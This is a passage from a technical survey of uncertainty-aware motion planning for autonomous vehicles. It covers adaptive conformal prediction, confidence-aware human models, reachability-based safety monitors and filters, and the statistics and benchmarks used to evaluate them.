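$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{miss}_t).$$

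α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and miss is 1 if the person left the region and 0 if she stayed inside. With α and γ both 0.05, one miss lowers the working rate from 0.05 to 0.0025. Each hit raises it by 0.0025, so 19 hits return it to 0.05.

With 99 past errors, a rate of 0.0025 gives an infinite radius, because a finite radius at that rate requires 399. The radius becomes finite again after three hits, when it equals the largest past error. With 399 past errors, the radius is finite immediately after the miss. But if the driver leaves that region too, the rate falls to −0.045 and the radius is infinite for 19 steps, or 9.5 seconds if each step lasts half a second.

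The rule also narrows the margin when a driver is predictable. If she brakes as forecast for 20 seconds, the 40 hits in that time raise the working rate from 0.05 to 0.15, so the radius leaves out the largest 15 percent of past errors. If she then accelerates, the vehicle has a smaller margin than when it first detected her.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever the data, the average miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

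$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With both settings at 0.05, this limit is 20/T. Over a ten-second encounter, or 20 steps, the limit is 1, which any miss rate satisfies. The average miss rate is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after 2,000 steps, or about 17 minutes. With γ = 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, this takes more than two and a half hours. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage averaged over a stream of data as a weaker guarantee. For example, a forecast that covers the whole road at 19 steps out of 20 and nothing at the twentieth would meet a 95 percent target exactly.

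Gibbs and Candès illustrated the method with daily stock prices, where each error is known the next day. In traffic, the error of a three-second forecast is known only three seconds later. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022), Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues therefore score the forecast made three seconds ago and apply the result to the current one. Their guarantee covers only the forecast one step ahead. When the method gives an infinite radius, they use the largest physically possible error instead, so after repeated misses the planner is close to using the reachable sets of the previous section.

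Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that dodges a frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each risk level. At 2.5 percent risk, the drone's closest distance to the frisbee averaged about half that of a version that describes the errors with a Kalman filter. The drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2 percent of the runs in which its planner found a usable path, but the planner found one in only 83.8 percent of all runs, compared with 97.1 percent for the Kalman filter version. They attribute these planning failures to sudden jumps in the radius when the step size is too large. A vehicle therefore needs a fallback maneuver for the moments after a surprise, when the planner may find no usable path. Unlike a road user, a frisbee has no intentions and does not react to the drone.

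### Correcting the decision instead of the forecast

A large prediction error for a distant pedestrian widens the regions even if she is far from the vehicle's path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid this by adjusting the planner directly. Their robot's planner penalizes being near people, with a weight λ. The software raises λ when the nearest person is less than two metres away and lowers it when she is farther away.

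They tested the new method on one recorded scene with many pedestrians, from a single starting point to a single goal. A robot that ignored people arrived in 8.6 seconds but collided, and one with a fixed high weight never arrived. A robot that used adaptive conformal regions took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at all three step sizes. The new method took 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at three of its four step sizes, but collided at the smallest. The recorded pedestrians could not step aside, so some of the collisions in the conformal-region runs happened when people walked into the stationary robot.

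The guarantee limits the average loss over the drive, and the loss in this test is based on distance. A robot could therefore meet a target of two metres by spending half its time touching a person and half four metres away. Even in the collision-free runs, the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone. The proof also requires some setting of λ that makes the robot safe within a fixed number of steps, whatever people do. No such setting exists on a road, where an oncoming car can hit a stationary one. Lekeufack and colleagues say that showing a safe decision exists requires knowledge of the particular domain.

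### Checking a network's own uncertainty

Many learned predictors already output a variance, and the planner could use it directly if it were accurate. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CCTR*, tested predictors on 10,000 scenes from Argoverse, a public driving dataset. For each confidence level p, they measured how often the true position was below the predicted p-quantile. This frequency was below p for all the networks they plotted, so they concluded that the networks were over-confident.

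That conclusion is doubtful, because the researchers define a position as below the quantile only if both of its coordinates are. For a perfect predictor with independent errors in the two coordinates, this happens with probability p², not p. The average gap between p and p² is 0.167, and the five networks they evaluated had gaps of 0.149 to 0.157. If they computed the measure as they define it, these gaps don't show that the variances are too small.

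Their planning results are stronger evidence that the variances need correcting. Because 14 percent of individual predictions were, by their measure, too uncertain, they trained a small network to rescale each variance according to the scene. With forecasts from HiVT, one of the five networks, this reduced the average distance between a planner's path and a human driver's path from 7.9 to 4.3, while multiplying every variance by the same factor reduced it only to 6.3. The result suggests that one correction for all scenes is too crude, though similarity to a human's path does not measure safety.

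### Measured margins and model confidence

Inferring β and measuring errors have different strengths:

| | Inferring β | Fixed conformal radius | Adaptive conformal radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A reward, or a predictor that outputs a variance | For 95 percent coverage, 19 recordings for one step and 199 for ten | A running record of recent errors |
| Response to a surprise | At the next action | None until an engineer recalibrates | After a miss, which takes three seconds to show for a three-second forecast |
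| Guarantee | None if the model is wrong | Average coverage for exchangeable encounters | Average miss rate over a long run |
| Meaning of a wide forecast | This person does not fit the model | Past errors were large | Recent errors were large |

Lindemann and colleagues point out that planners that infer a person's intentions or β have valid safety guarantees only under strong assumptions about people. However, their own radius is the same whether a driver is behaving as forecast or has just departed from the forecast three times.

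An engineer can combine the two approaches by measuring each error in units of the forecast's current width. Suppose the filter widens the network's standard deviation from σ to σ/√β. For each recorded encounter, the engineer runs the filter and saves the largest ratio of error to widened standard deviation. The 95th smallest of 99 such ratios replaces the multiplier of 0.094 that follows from Nakamura and Bansal's hand-picked 7.5 percent. If that ratio is 2 and σ is 0.5 metres per second squared, the allowed deviation is ±1 at full confidence and ±5.8 at β = 0.03, compared with ±0.05 and ±0.27 under their setting. The margin then adjusts to each person and has the usual average coverage for exchangeable encounters.

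None of the planning studies described here tests this combination. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) comes closest. Its planner chooses actions using a belief about what it cannot observe, and rules out unsafe ones using adaptive conformal regions.

Average coverage can still hide failures in the few encounters where confidence collapses. The engineer can calibrate these encounters separately to give them their own guarantee, but they are rare. If confidence collapses in one encounter out of 100, collecting the minimum of 19 takes about 1,900 recordings. Dividing the risk over ten steps raises this to about 19,900, and the engineer has to collect new recordings if a change in the planner alters how people respond.

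## Combining the model with a worst-case safety monitor

A margin that covers 95 percent of encounters leaves 5 percent uncovered, and a driver can move outside even a wide forecast. Many engineers therefore add a *safety monitor*, software that monitors the planner and takes control when a collision is about to become unavoidable. A strict monitor is designed for the case where the other driver is trying to crash into the ego vehicle, so it needs no model of what she wants.

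### A game against the other driver

The safety monitor in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the joint state x of two cars, which consists of the other car's relative position in two directions, its relative heading, and the two speeds. A function l(x) measures the separation between the cars and is zero or negative when they collide. The *backward reachable tube* is the set of joint states from which the other driver could force a collision within a time horizon T, however well the ego vehicle responds.

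Software finds the tube by working backward from the collision states. It solves

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau}+H,\;\; l(x)-V\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,0)=l(x),$$

where τ runs from 0 back to −T and H, the *Hamiltonian*, is

$$H=\max_{u_E}\;\min_{u_H}\;\nabla V\cdot f(x,u_H,u_E).$$

V is the smallest separation the cars will reach if both sides play optimally, and f is the rate at which the joint state changes. The ego vehicle picks its action u_E to raise V, and the other driver picks u_H to lower it. The term l(x) − V makes V record the closest approach, so a state that leads to brief contact counts as unsafe even if the cars then separate. The tube is the set of states where V is zero or less.

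For two cars in one lane, the tube can be computed from their stopping distances. Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car, both at 14 metres per second, and can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. If the car ahead can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, it can stop in 9.8 metres, while the ego vehicle needs 24.5. At these speeds, the tube therefore contains every gap up to 14.7 metres.

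A forward reachable set is much more cautious because it does not account for the ego vehicle's ability to respond. The car ahead could stop within 9.8 metres, so if the ego vehicle is to hold its speed for three seconds and cover 42 metres, it needs a gap of 32 metres to stay out of the forward set. With the backward tube, a gap less than half as large is enough because the ego vehicle has to brake only if the other car does.

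The tube can still grow without limit if the other car is faster or more powerful than the ego vehicle, since it could then chase the ego vehicle down from any distance. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) avoid this by giving both cars the same power, steering and friction limits. They note that real cars differ, so the engineer then has to choose a finite horizon, and the guarantee holds only over that horizon.

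Even a worst-case tube protects the ego vehicle only up to its horizon, which Tian and colleagues set to two seconds. In the car-following example, a two-second tube ends at a gap of 10.2 metres, but the car ahead can force a collision from gaps of up to 14.7 metres. At a gap of 12 metres, the monitor detects no danger, yet if the car ahead brakes fully, the ego vehicle hits it after 2.3 seconds at 4.6 metres per second.

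### Taking over at the edge

Solving the game also gives the ego vehicle's best escape, the *safety control*:

$$u_E^{*}=\arg\max_{u_E}\;\min_{u_H}\;\nabla V\cdot f(x,u_H,u_E).$$

The monitor does not override the planner while V is positive, and applies this control only when the joint state reaches the edge of the tube. Engineers call such a monitor *least restrictive*. It works with any planner, including a neural network whose decisions nobody can explain, because the safety argument does not depend on what the planner does inside the safe region.

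The argument still assumes that the sensors report both cars' states correctly, the motion models match the cars, and the other driver's actions lie in the set U_H that the game allows. A tube for two cars also gives no protection against a third, so the safety control may steer away from one car and into another.

Solving the game in five dimensions takes hours, so the software does this in advance, stores V and its gradient, and looks them up during the drive.

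### Letting the model limit the opponent

The monitor intervenes too often when U_H includes everything a car can physically do. A driver in a roundabout usually eases off when the ego vehicle merges ahead of her. The full tube also covers the case where she speeds up and steers into the ego vehicle, so the monitor aborts the merge. Tian and colleagues keep the game but remove the actions that are very improbable under a model of her behavior. They use β to decide how far to trust that model.

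Their model is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader chooses first and a follower responds. The driver may play either role, and in both she picks a whole two-second trajectory 𝐮_H by the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(\mathbf u_H\mid \text{follow},\beta)\propto e^{\beta R_H(\mathbf u_H,\,\mathbf u_E)},\qquad P(\mathbf u_H\mid \text{lead},\beta)\propto e^{\beta R_H(\mathbf u_H,\,\mathbf u_E^{*}(\mathbf u_H))}.$$

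A follower takes the ego vehicle's plan 𝐮_E as given and chooses her best reply to it. A leader expects the ego vehicle to choose its best reply 𝐮_E*(𝐮_H) to her own trajectory 𝐮_H, so she may hold her speed because she expects it to wait. Her reward R_H combines speed, comfort, staying on her path, progress and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded traffic.

Her role and how well the game describes her are unknown, so the software keeps a joint probability distribution over the role and β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. At each time step, it compares her last two seconds of motion with the six combinations of role and β and updates the distribution using Bayes' rule.

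Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other driver can slow down, hold her speed or speed up while the ego vehicle merges. Her rewards for these actions, in that order, are 0, −1 and −3 if she is a follower and −3, −1 and 0 if she is a leader. All six combinations of role and β start out equally likely, and she keeps slowing down. After 11 updates, almost all of the belief is on a follower with β = 20, and the probability that she speeds up, averaged over the belief, is below 0.001.

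At that point, the software stops guarding against trajectories in which the road user speeds up, because Tian and colleagues remove every trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less. The software then finds the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate at any moment in the remaining trajectories, and these four numbers become the new U_H. If she brakes briefly at 3 metres per second squared in one remaining trajectory and accelerates briefly at 1 in another, the game lets her use any acceleration from −3 to 1 for the full two seconds. The tube is therefore larger than the remaining trajectories alone would require.

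The software then looks up the tube for these bounds in a bank of precomputed tubes.

If she now holds her speed once, almost all of the belief moves to β = 1, the probability that she speeds up returns to 3.5 percent, and the bounds widen again. In this example, the tube shrinks after 11 consistent updates but grows after one surprise, which favors safety.

Two details of the method weaken this advantage. If the software updates ten times a second, consecutive two-second stretches share 95 percent of their motion, so the 11 updates contain only about one second of new evidence. The software also has to use a sample of trajectories. If the belief moves entirely to a β near zero, every trajectory in a sample of N gets a probability of about 1/N. With more than 1,000 trajectories, all of them fall below the threshold, even though the tube should then be at its largest. An engineer who samples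 more trajectories therefore has to lower the threshold too.

### Fewer overrides with cooperative drivers

Tian and colleagues simulated three kinds of driver: one who plays the game well, one who plays it noisily, and a distracted one who keeps constant controls and ignores the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's planner always assumed the driver would follow, so it was sometimes wrong and needed the monitor. Each row of the table averages 20 interactions. An override is a time step in which the safety control replaces the planner's action.

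| Scene and driver | Overrides, full tube | Overrides, confidence-aware tube | Gain in ego vehicle's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, plays the game | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway lane change, plays the game | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24% |
| Highway lane change, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 15% |
| Highway lane change, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

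No interaction in the table ended in a collision, but 20 runs per row are too few to show that collisions are rare. The monitor intervened far less often than the full tube with drivers who fitted the model, and about as often with drivers who did not. The paper's text reports about 20 percent fewer activations at the roundabout, but a fall from 23.3 to 4.7 is 80 percent.

Tian and colleagues then tested the method in the roundabout again, removing one part at a time. When the software inferred the driver's role but not β, the ego vehicle collided with distracted drivers in 25 percent of interactions. These drivers behaved in ways the game model ruled out, and the software had no way to detect that the model was wrong.

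Keeping β but replacing the game model with a model of a driver who ignores the ego vehicle led to no collisions, but overrides with cooperative drivers rose to 24.7, slightly more than with the full tube. That model does not fit a driver who makes room, so confidence stayed low and the monitor guarded against everything. The β estimate therefore prevents the collisions, and the game model is needed to shrink the tube.

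The distracted driver is a fairly easy test of the β estimate because she ignores the ego vehicle from the start, which gives the software evidence against the model before the cars get close. A harder test would be a driver who slows down for two seconds, as a follower would, and then accelerates, but none of the three simulated drivers does this.

### Real drivers enter the tube

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of cars, treating one car as the ego vehicle, and checked when the pair entered each tube. For comparison, they computed the smallest tube their approach could produce if it knew the future, using the lowest and highest controls the other driver actually used over the next two seconds.

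The confidence-aware tube was smaller than the full one and flagged fewer interactions as unsafe. But human drivers entered even the smallest tube, meaning the other car could have hit them using only the accelerations and turns it was about to make, in the worst possible order. Tian and colleagues attribute these entries to the adversarial game and to the way they turn trajectories into bounds.

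They also found that the confidence-aware tube was larger on average than the smallest tube, and concluded that it preserves the quality of the monitor. The average is weak support for this, because a tube that is 50 percent too large nine times out of ten and 30 percent too small the tenth time is still 42 percent too large on average. Comparing areas also does not show whether one tube contains the other. Safety depends on how often the driver's next actions fall outside the bounds.

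### When the tube grows too late

The smaller tube, like the one Nakamura and Bansal compute, protects only against driver actions within the bounds used to compute it. If the driver acts outside those bounds, β should fall and the tube should grow, so safety seems to depend on how quickly β falls. But even an immediate response can be too late, because the cars may already be inside the larger tube.

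In the car-following example, suppose the model is confident that the car ahead will brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. The tube then ends at a gap of 4.9 metres instead of 14.7, so the planner may use any gap in between. If the gap is 10 metres and the car ahead brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle hits it at about 6 metres per second, even if the software detects the change at once and the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can. If detection takes half a second, the impact speed is almost 10 metres per second.

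A quick drop in β therefore reduces the harm but cannot restore the guarantee. The vehicle is at risk whenever it is inside the full tube but outside the restricted one, and this region is wider when the driver has fitted the model well so far.

The restricted bounds also depend on the ego vehicle's plan, because a follower responds to that plan. Once the monitor overrides the plan, the prediction no longer applies. A driver who was slowing to let the ego vehicle in may speed up again when the ego vehicle aborts the merge, and the bounds may not include that acceleration.

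Tian and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee because the full tube holds the vehicle back. They mention the "frozen robot" problem, in which a robot in dense traffic finds no acceptable move. In their simulations, the full tube overrode the planner even when the driver was making room. People routinely drive inside the tube. Their method removes only very improbable trajectories, and it returns toward the full set when the model fails. Leung and colleagues do use the full tube, but they had conceded in an earlier version of their study, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), that absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic.

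The argument for keeping the full tube is that a monitor should catch the planner's mistakes, and it does this best when it does not share them. In Tian and colleagues' system, the planner and the monitor both use the game model. If the model wrongly predicts that a driver will yield, the planner merges in front of her and the monitor stays inactive, both because of that prediction. Only the β estimate can reveal the error, and only after the driver's behavior departs from the prediction.

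Human driving behavior does not answer the question either. A driver who enters the tube relies on the other driver not to take the worst-case action, and is nearly always right. The 200 recordings show how often drivers enter the tube, but they contain too few encounters to show how often that reliance is mistaken.

The choice may reasonably differ between scenes. On a two-way road, the full tube would stop all traffic, as the widest forward sets do, so it has to be restricted somehow. At a roundabout, the ego vehicle can wait, so the full tube mostly causes delay.

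### Trusting the forecast completely

Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, restrict the opponent's actions without estimating confidence. They sorted the accelerations and turning rates in predicted trajectories into six driving modes: slowing, steady driving, speeding up, left turn, right turn and driving round a roundabout. Each mode has its own bounds and its own precomputed tube. During the drive, the software matches the forecast to a mode and uses that mode's tube.

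They calculate the probability that the method keeps the cars safe by multiplying the probability of the predicted trajectory by the probability that the trajectory belongs to the chosen mode. If these are 0.6 and 0.9, the result is 54 percent, which is a poor guarantee for a safety system.

In simulation, the ego vehicle had a target speed of 2 metres per second and crossed paths with another car in six situations. By the paper's counts, the two cars came within a metre of each other a total of 55 times without a safety controller, 4 times with the mode tubes and 2 times with the full tube. In five of the six situations, the ego vehicle stayed 15 to 37 percent closer to its planned path with the mode tubes than with the full tube. In the sixth, with the mode tubes, it steered toward the kerb to avoid the other car, and a separate controller for kerbs then took over and pushed it farther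 off course. Its largest deviation in that situation was four times that with the full tube.

The simulated driver did exactly what the software predicted, so these results measure the benefit of a correct forecast but not the effect of a wrong one. The method falls back to the full tube when a forecast matches none of the six modes. This fallback depends on the forecast, so a driver who turns left after a confident forecast of steady driving does not trigger it until the forecast changes.

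### Keeping the full tube and softening its effects

Leung and colleagues leave the tube at full size and change what happens at its edge. The safety control is usually extreme, such as full steering or full braking, and ignores the planner's goal. They observe that near the edge several actions often keep the vehicle safe, and they compute the whole set:

$$\Big\{u_E:\;\min_{u_H}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u_E,u_H)\ge 0\Big\}.$$

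Any action in this set keeps V from falling, whatever the other driver does. When V drops below a small threshold, a low-level controller running 100 times a second follows the planner's path as closely as it can using only actions from an approximation of this set.

They tested this on a full-size car that had to swap lanes with another car in a short distance, as when one car joins a motorway while another leaves it. The car avoided collisions even when the other car drove dangerously. It moved more smoothly than with a controller that switches to the safety control, which made it swerve more violently off the road in the 2018 experiments. The gentler response does not shrink the tube, so the monitor still intervenes as early as before.

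Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, give the planner a model of the monitor instead. An ordinary planner may choose an efficient path that takes the car to the edge of the tube, where the monitor forces an inefficient maneuver that the planner did not predict. *SHARP*'s planner estimates how likely the other driver is to cause such an override and includes the resulting loss of efficiency when it compares paths.

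Here the planner uses the Boltzmann model and the joint belief over β and the driver's intention only to anticipate overrides. To keep computation manageable, it limits its tree of possible futures to 70 nodes and favors branches in which different overrides occur. Computing each plan takes about 60 milliseconds. In one simulated overtaking scene, the car ahead is about to change lanes. The ego vehicle follows at a distance, without triggering the monitor, and passes once the other car has moved over.

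Hu and colleagues tested overtaking and a junction, each with 50 recorded trajectories of human drivers. They report that their planner lowered the average driving cost by at least 16 percent in every scene, compared with a planner that had the same monitor and the same estimate of the driver's intentions but did not anticipate the monitor's overrides. Their planner also did better when the simulated driver reacted to the ego vehicle, although the model leaves out such reactions. These reactions lower β, as they did in Tian and colleagues' test without the game model.

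In this design, an error in β makes the vehicle slower or less comfortable but does not remove the guarantee of the full tube, as it can in Tian and colleagues' design. However, where the full tube covers the whole road, a planner can anticipate overrides but cannot avoid them. Hu and colleagues also note that the method does not yet run in real time with several people and that it assumes accurate observation of the other driver.

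### Worst case first, probability second

The worst-case check in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* uses the full tube. Outside the tube, a look-up that takes a few milliseconds is enough. Inside it, the software takes 30 to 50 milliseconds to compute a forecast, which it narrows or widens according to a confidence estimate. It raises a warning if the collision probability exceeds a threshold, such as 5 percent, but does not control the car.

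In one simulated cut-in, the ego vehicle travelled at 30 metres per second, a car moved into its lane at 25, and they collided after 5 seconds. The two vehicles were inside the tube by 2.0 seconds, but the estimated collision probability was still below 5 percent. By 2.4 seconds, it had risen to about 20 percent, compared with 10 percent for the same forecast without the confidence estimate. When the other car travelled at 27 metres per second and just avoided a crash, the probability peaked at 3 percent with the confidence estimate and 16 percent without it, so the confidence estimate also prevented a false alarm.

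These gains came mostly from narrowing the forecast. The study's β multiplies the standard deviation, so a larger value means less confidence, the reverse of the usual convention. In the simulated cut-ins, the belief over β settled on the smallest value, 1/3, so the network's own uncertainty was too large. The experiments show that the filter can correct a forecast that is too uncertain, but they hardly test whether it detects one that is confident and wrong.

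The warning also comes after the worst-case safety guarantee is lost, because two cars inside the tube may, by definition, collide whatever the ego vehicle does. At 2.0 seconds in the crash scene, the guarantee was gone, but the model's predictions did not indicate danger. A monitor that takes control at the edge of the tube would have acted by then, but it would also have acted in many encounters that would have ended safely anyway.

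### Confidence in the ego vehicle's own policy

A monitor can also adjust to how reliable the planner is. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, October 2026), a preliminary study, uses a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into steering and speed. A confidence score between 0 and 1 estimates how far to trust that network on the current input. Although this score is also written as β, it does not estimate how well a model fits another person.

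The score sets how cautiously a *safety filter*, another name for a monitor that can override the planner, behaves. The filter tracks a clearance h, the room that the car would have left if it started its best emergency stop now. At each step it changes the network's action as little as possible while ensuring that

$$h_{t+1}-h_t\ge-\gamma\,h_t .$$

With γ = 0.08, the clearance may shrink by at most 8 percent per step, so the filter intervenes early. With γ = 0.55, it may shrink by up to 55 percent. If the clearance is 2 metres, it must be at least 1.84 metres at the next step under the strict setting and 0.9 metres under the loose one. Borquez and Fisac choose γ between these values according to the score.

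The researchers tested this in a racing simulator. They trained the network on tracks with gentle corners and tested it on tracks with sharp ones. The filter assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05, and in half of the tests the researchers reduced the actual coefficient to 0.6 without changing the filter. The table gives the number of crashes in 60 laps and the average time of completed laps.

| Filter | Crashes, expected friction | Lap time | Crashes, low friction | Lap time |
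|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none completed |
| γ = 0.08 | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| γ = 0.55 | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| γ set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

When friction was as expected, every setting was safe, and the adjustable filter was about as fast as the loose one. On the slippery track, it avoided the loose filter's crashes and was half a second faster per lap than the strict one.

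Adjusting this filter gives up less safety than shrinking a tube does. As long as the filter's assumptions hold, every value of γ keeps the car safe, and a higher score only lets it come closer to the boundary of the safe set. Tian and colleagues' monitor shrinks the tube, which moves that boundary.

When the assumptions fail, the method works only if confidence is low in the places where the filter is wrong, as Borquez and Fisac state. Their confidence score measures how familiar the sensor readings are, and the sensors cannot detect friction. The score fell at the sharp corners because the network had not been trained on such corners, which happened to be where low friction mattered most. On a familiar corner with ice on it, the score would stay high and the filter would stay permissive.

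A score based on familiarity also misses a driver who is about to ignore a stop sign. An estimate, β, of how well a model fits that driver could detect when she starts to depart from the model's predictions, and it could set γ in the same way, with the full tube still enforced. The vehicle would then stay farther from the tube's edge around people the model predicts poorly, and an error in β would reduce that distance without affecting the worst-case guarantee. Borquez and Fisac's experiment does not test this, because the hazards in it are the walls of a race track.

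## Testing a confidence-aware system

A test of a confidence-aware system has to cover situations where a road user departs from the model and situations where everyone behaves as predicted. In the first case, the vehicle should respond while it can still avoid a collision. In the second, it should get through traffic almost as fast as a vehicle that always treats its predictions as certain. If only the first case were tested, a vehicle that brakes for everything would do well.

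### What to measure

| Quantity | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Share of encounters with any contact, and the impact speed | Leaving out collisions that the other driver causes |
| Overrides | Number of separate takeovers by the monitor, and how many were necessary | Counting time steps, which treats one long takeover like many short ones |
| Progress | Travel time, and share of runs that reach the goal | Percentage gains in reward |
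| Coverage | Share of encounters in which the person stays inside the predicted region, and the region's area | Averaging over everyone, which hides the few people who depart from the model |
| Detection delay | Time from a scripted departure until the vehicle's plan changes | Stopping the clock when β falls, even if the plan stays the same |
| False alarms | Alarms per hour among people who behave as modeled | Ignoring how many people are in view |
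| Time to regain confidence | Time from the return to modeled behavior until the forecast is as narrow as before | Treating a shorter time as always better |

The tester can check whether an override was necessary by rerunning the encounter from the same moment with the monitor switched off. If no collision follows, the override was unnecessary and only delayed the vehicle.

Tian and colleagues measure progress as the change in the ego vehicle's reward divided by the size of the old reward, so a rise from −10 to −7.2 is a gain of 28 percent. If an engineer adds 100 to every reward, the vehicle drives exactly as before and its progress in seconds or metres is unchanged, but the gain in reward falls to 3 percent.

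A single score can hide the trade-off between safety and progress. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, which gives a run zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. A planner that freezes at every junction therefore gets the same score as one that crashes at every junction. A run also scores zero if another driver causes a collision, because the collision ends the run before the ego vehicle reaches its goal. The score therefore doesn't show who was at fault.

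### How many runs

If the true collision rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no collision in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the tester can rule out every rate for which this chance is below 5 percent. The highest rate left is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Tian and colleagues had 20 collision-free runs for each combination of scene and driver, which gives a p_max of 13.9 percent, or about one collision in seven. Pooling their monitor's 120 collision-free runs lowers p_max to 2.5 percent, but that limit applies only to an equal mix of those scenes and drivers. Showing a collision rate below 1 percent takes 299 collision-free runs, and showing one below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. If one collision occurs, showing a rate below 1 percent takes 473 runs in total.

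The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Ten hours of driving without one show a rate below about 0.3 per hour.

Comparing two systems takes more data unless the difference is large. When Tian and colleagues removed the β estimate, the ego vehicle collided with distracted drivers in 25 percent of interactions. If that test also had 20 runs, there were five collisions without the estimate and none with it, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 20. A tester needs about 2,300 runs of each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 2 percent collision rate and a 1 percent rate.

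These numbers assume independent runs, but simulated runs often are not independent. Suppose a tester makes 300 runs by running each of 30 scenes ten times with slightly different starting speeds. If the outcomes within a scene have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the collision rate after no collisions is about 5 percent.

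### Replay, simulation and trials with people

In replay, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle brakes for a false alarm, the recorded car behind may drive into it. If it merges into a gap that a real driver would have widened, the recorded car won't make room. Some tests also keep the ego vehicle on its recorded path and only compare its plan with that path. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, points out that such tests can't show the trade-off between safety and progress, because the recording fixes the ego vehicle's progress.

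Replay is still the best source of coverage and false-alarm figures, because the people in it are real. Those figures hold only while the ego vehicle stays close to the path of the car that made the recording, since the other drivers were responding to that car. Recordings also contain few surprises. Jeon and colleagues note that driving datasets are mostly uneventful, straight driving. Their simulator could not handle traffic lights or overpasses, so they kept only about 90,000 of more than 400,000 scenes, and the resulting benchmark can't include drivers running red lights.

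In reactive simulation, a program controls the other cars and how they respond to the ego vehicle, so the results depend on that program. If it simulates drivers with the same Boltzmann model and reward that the planner uses, β stays high in every run, and the test shows only that the software is consistent with itself.

Trials with real people and hardware expose sensor errors and computing delays that simulations leave out. But testers cannot ask volunteers to step in front of a moving car, so the dangerous cases need a dummy, or a trained driver who follows a script at low speed. Volunteers also know that they are in an experiment, which may change how they behave, and 299 runs with ten volunteers are far from independent.

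Adversarial tests search for behavior that causes a crash. They find failures quickly but can't estimate how often failures happen on the road. An unrestricted adversary can also cause collisions that no planner could avoid. The tester can check for these by rerunning each crash scene using a planner that knows the other driver's path in advance. If that planner crashes too, the collision was probably unavoidable and should be counted separately.

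### What the current benchmarks contain

The most widely used benchmark for planners is nuPlan, with about 1,300 hours of recorded city driving. *CarPLAN* (2026) shows its usual form, in which a planner gets one score among replayed cars and another among reactive ones. The reactive cars follow the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), which keeps each car on its lane's centre line and sets its acceleration by

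$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\big(1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}\big)-a\,(s^*/s)^2.$$

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* its desired gap, a its maximum acceleration, and δ a constant that sets how the acceleration decreases near the desired speed. Such a car brakes for whatever is ahead of it. It never changes lanes or drifts the way a car can when its driver is looking at a phone.

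The benchmark replays the recorded paths of pedestrians and cyclists instead of making them reactive. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that these people are often uncooperative and hard to model. BehaviorBench also replays their recorded paths. Neither benchmark therefore simulates the reactions of pedestrians, for whom researchers first developed the model confidence method.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars with a *diffusion* model, a neural network that generates trajectories by turning random noise into a path step by step. Only the cars with the most influence on the ego vehicle react, and the rest replay their recordings. On randomly chosen scenes, the human driver's recorded path scored 76 out of 100 with IDM traffic and 94 with the new traffic. Part of that gain comes from the replayed cars, because the human driver's path was recorded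 among them and already fits their motion.

The choice of traffic can also change which planner scores higher. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that assumes other cars keep their current velocity, and Diffusion-Planner is a learned planner. The table gives their scores on the same difficult nuPlan scenes. The first two rows come from Peng and colleagues, and the third comes from Distelzweig and colleagues, who tested their game-based planner in traffic controlled by SMART.

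| Traffic | PDM-Closed | Diffusion-Planner |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 75.2 | 68.8 |
| nuPlan-R's diffusion model | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| SMART | 74.0 | 63.1 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is fairer to learned planners. But Diffusion-Planner uses the same type of network as their traffic model, so it may do well because the simulated drivers resemble its own forecasts. In SMART traffic, which is also learned from data, the rule-based planner is ahead again. Collision rates also vary with the traffic model. In *AutoWorld* (2026), the same rule-based planner had a collision rate of 34.5 percent with one learned simulator and 10.5 percent with another.

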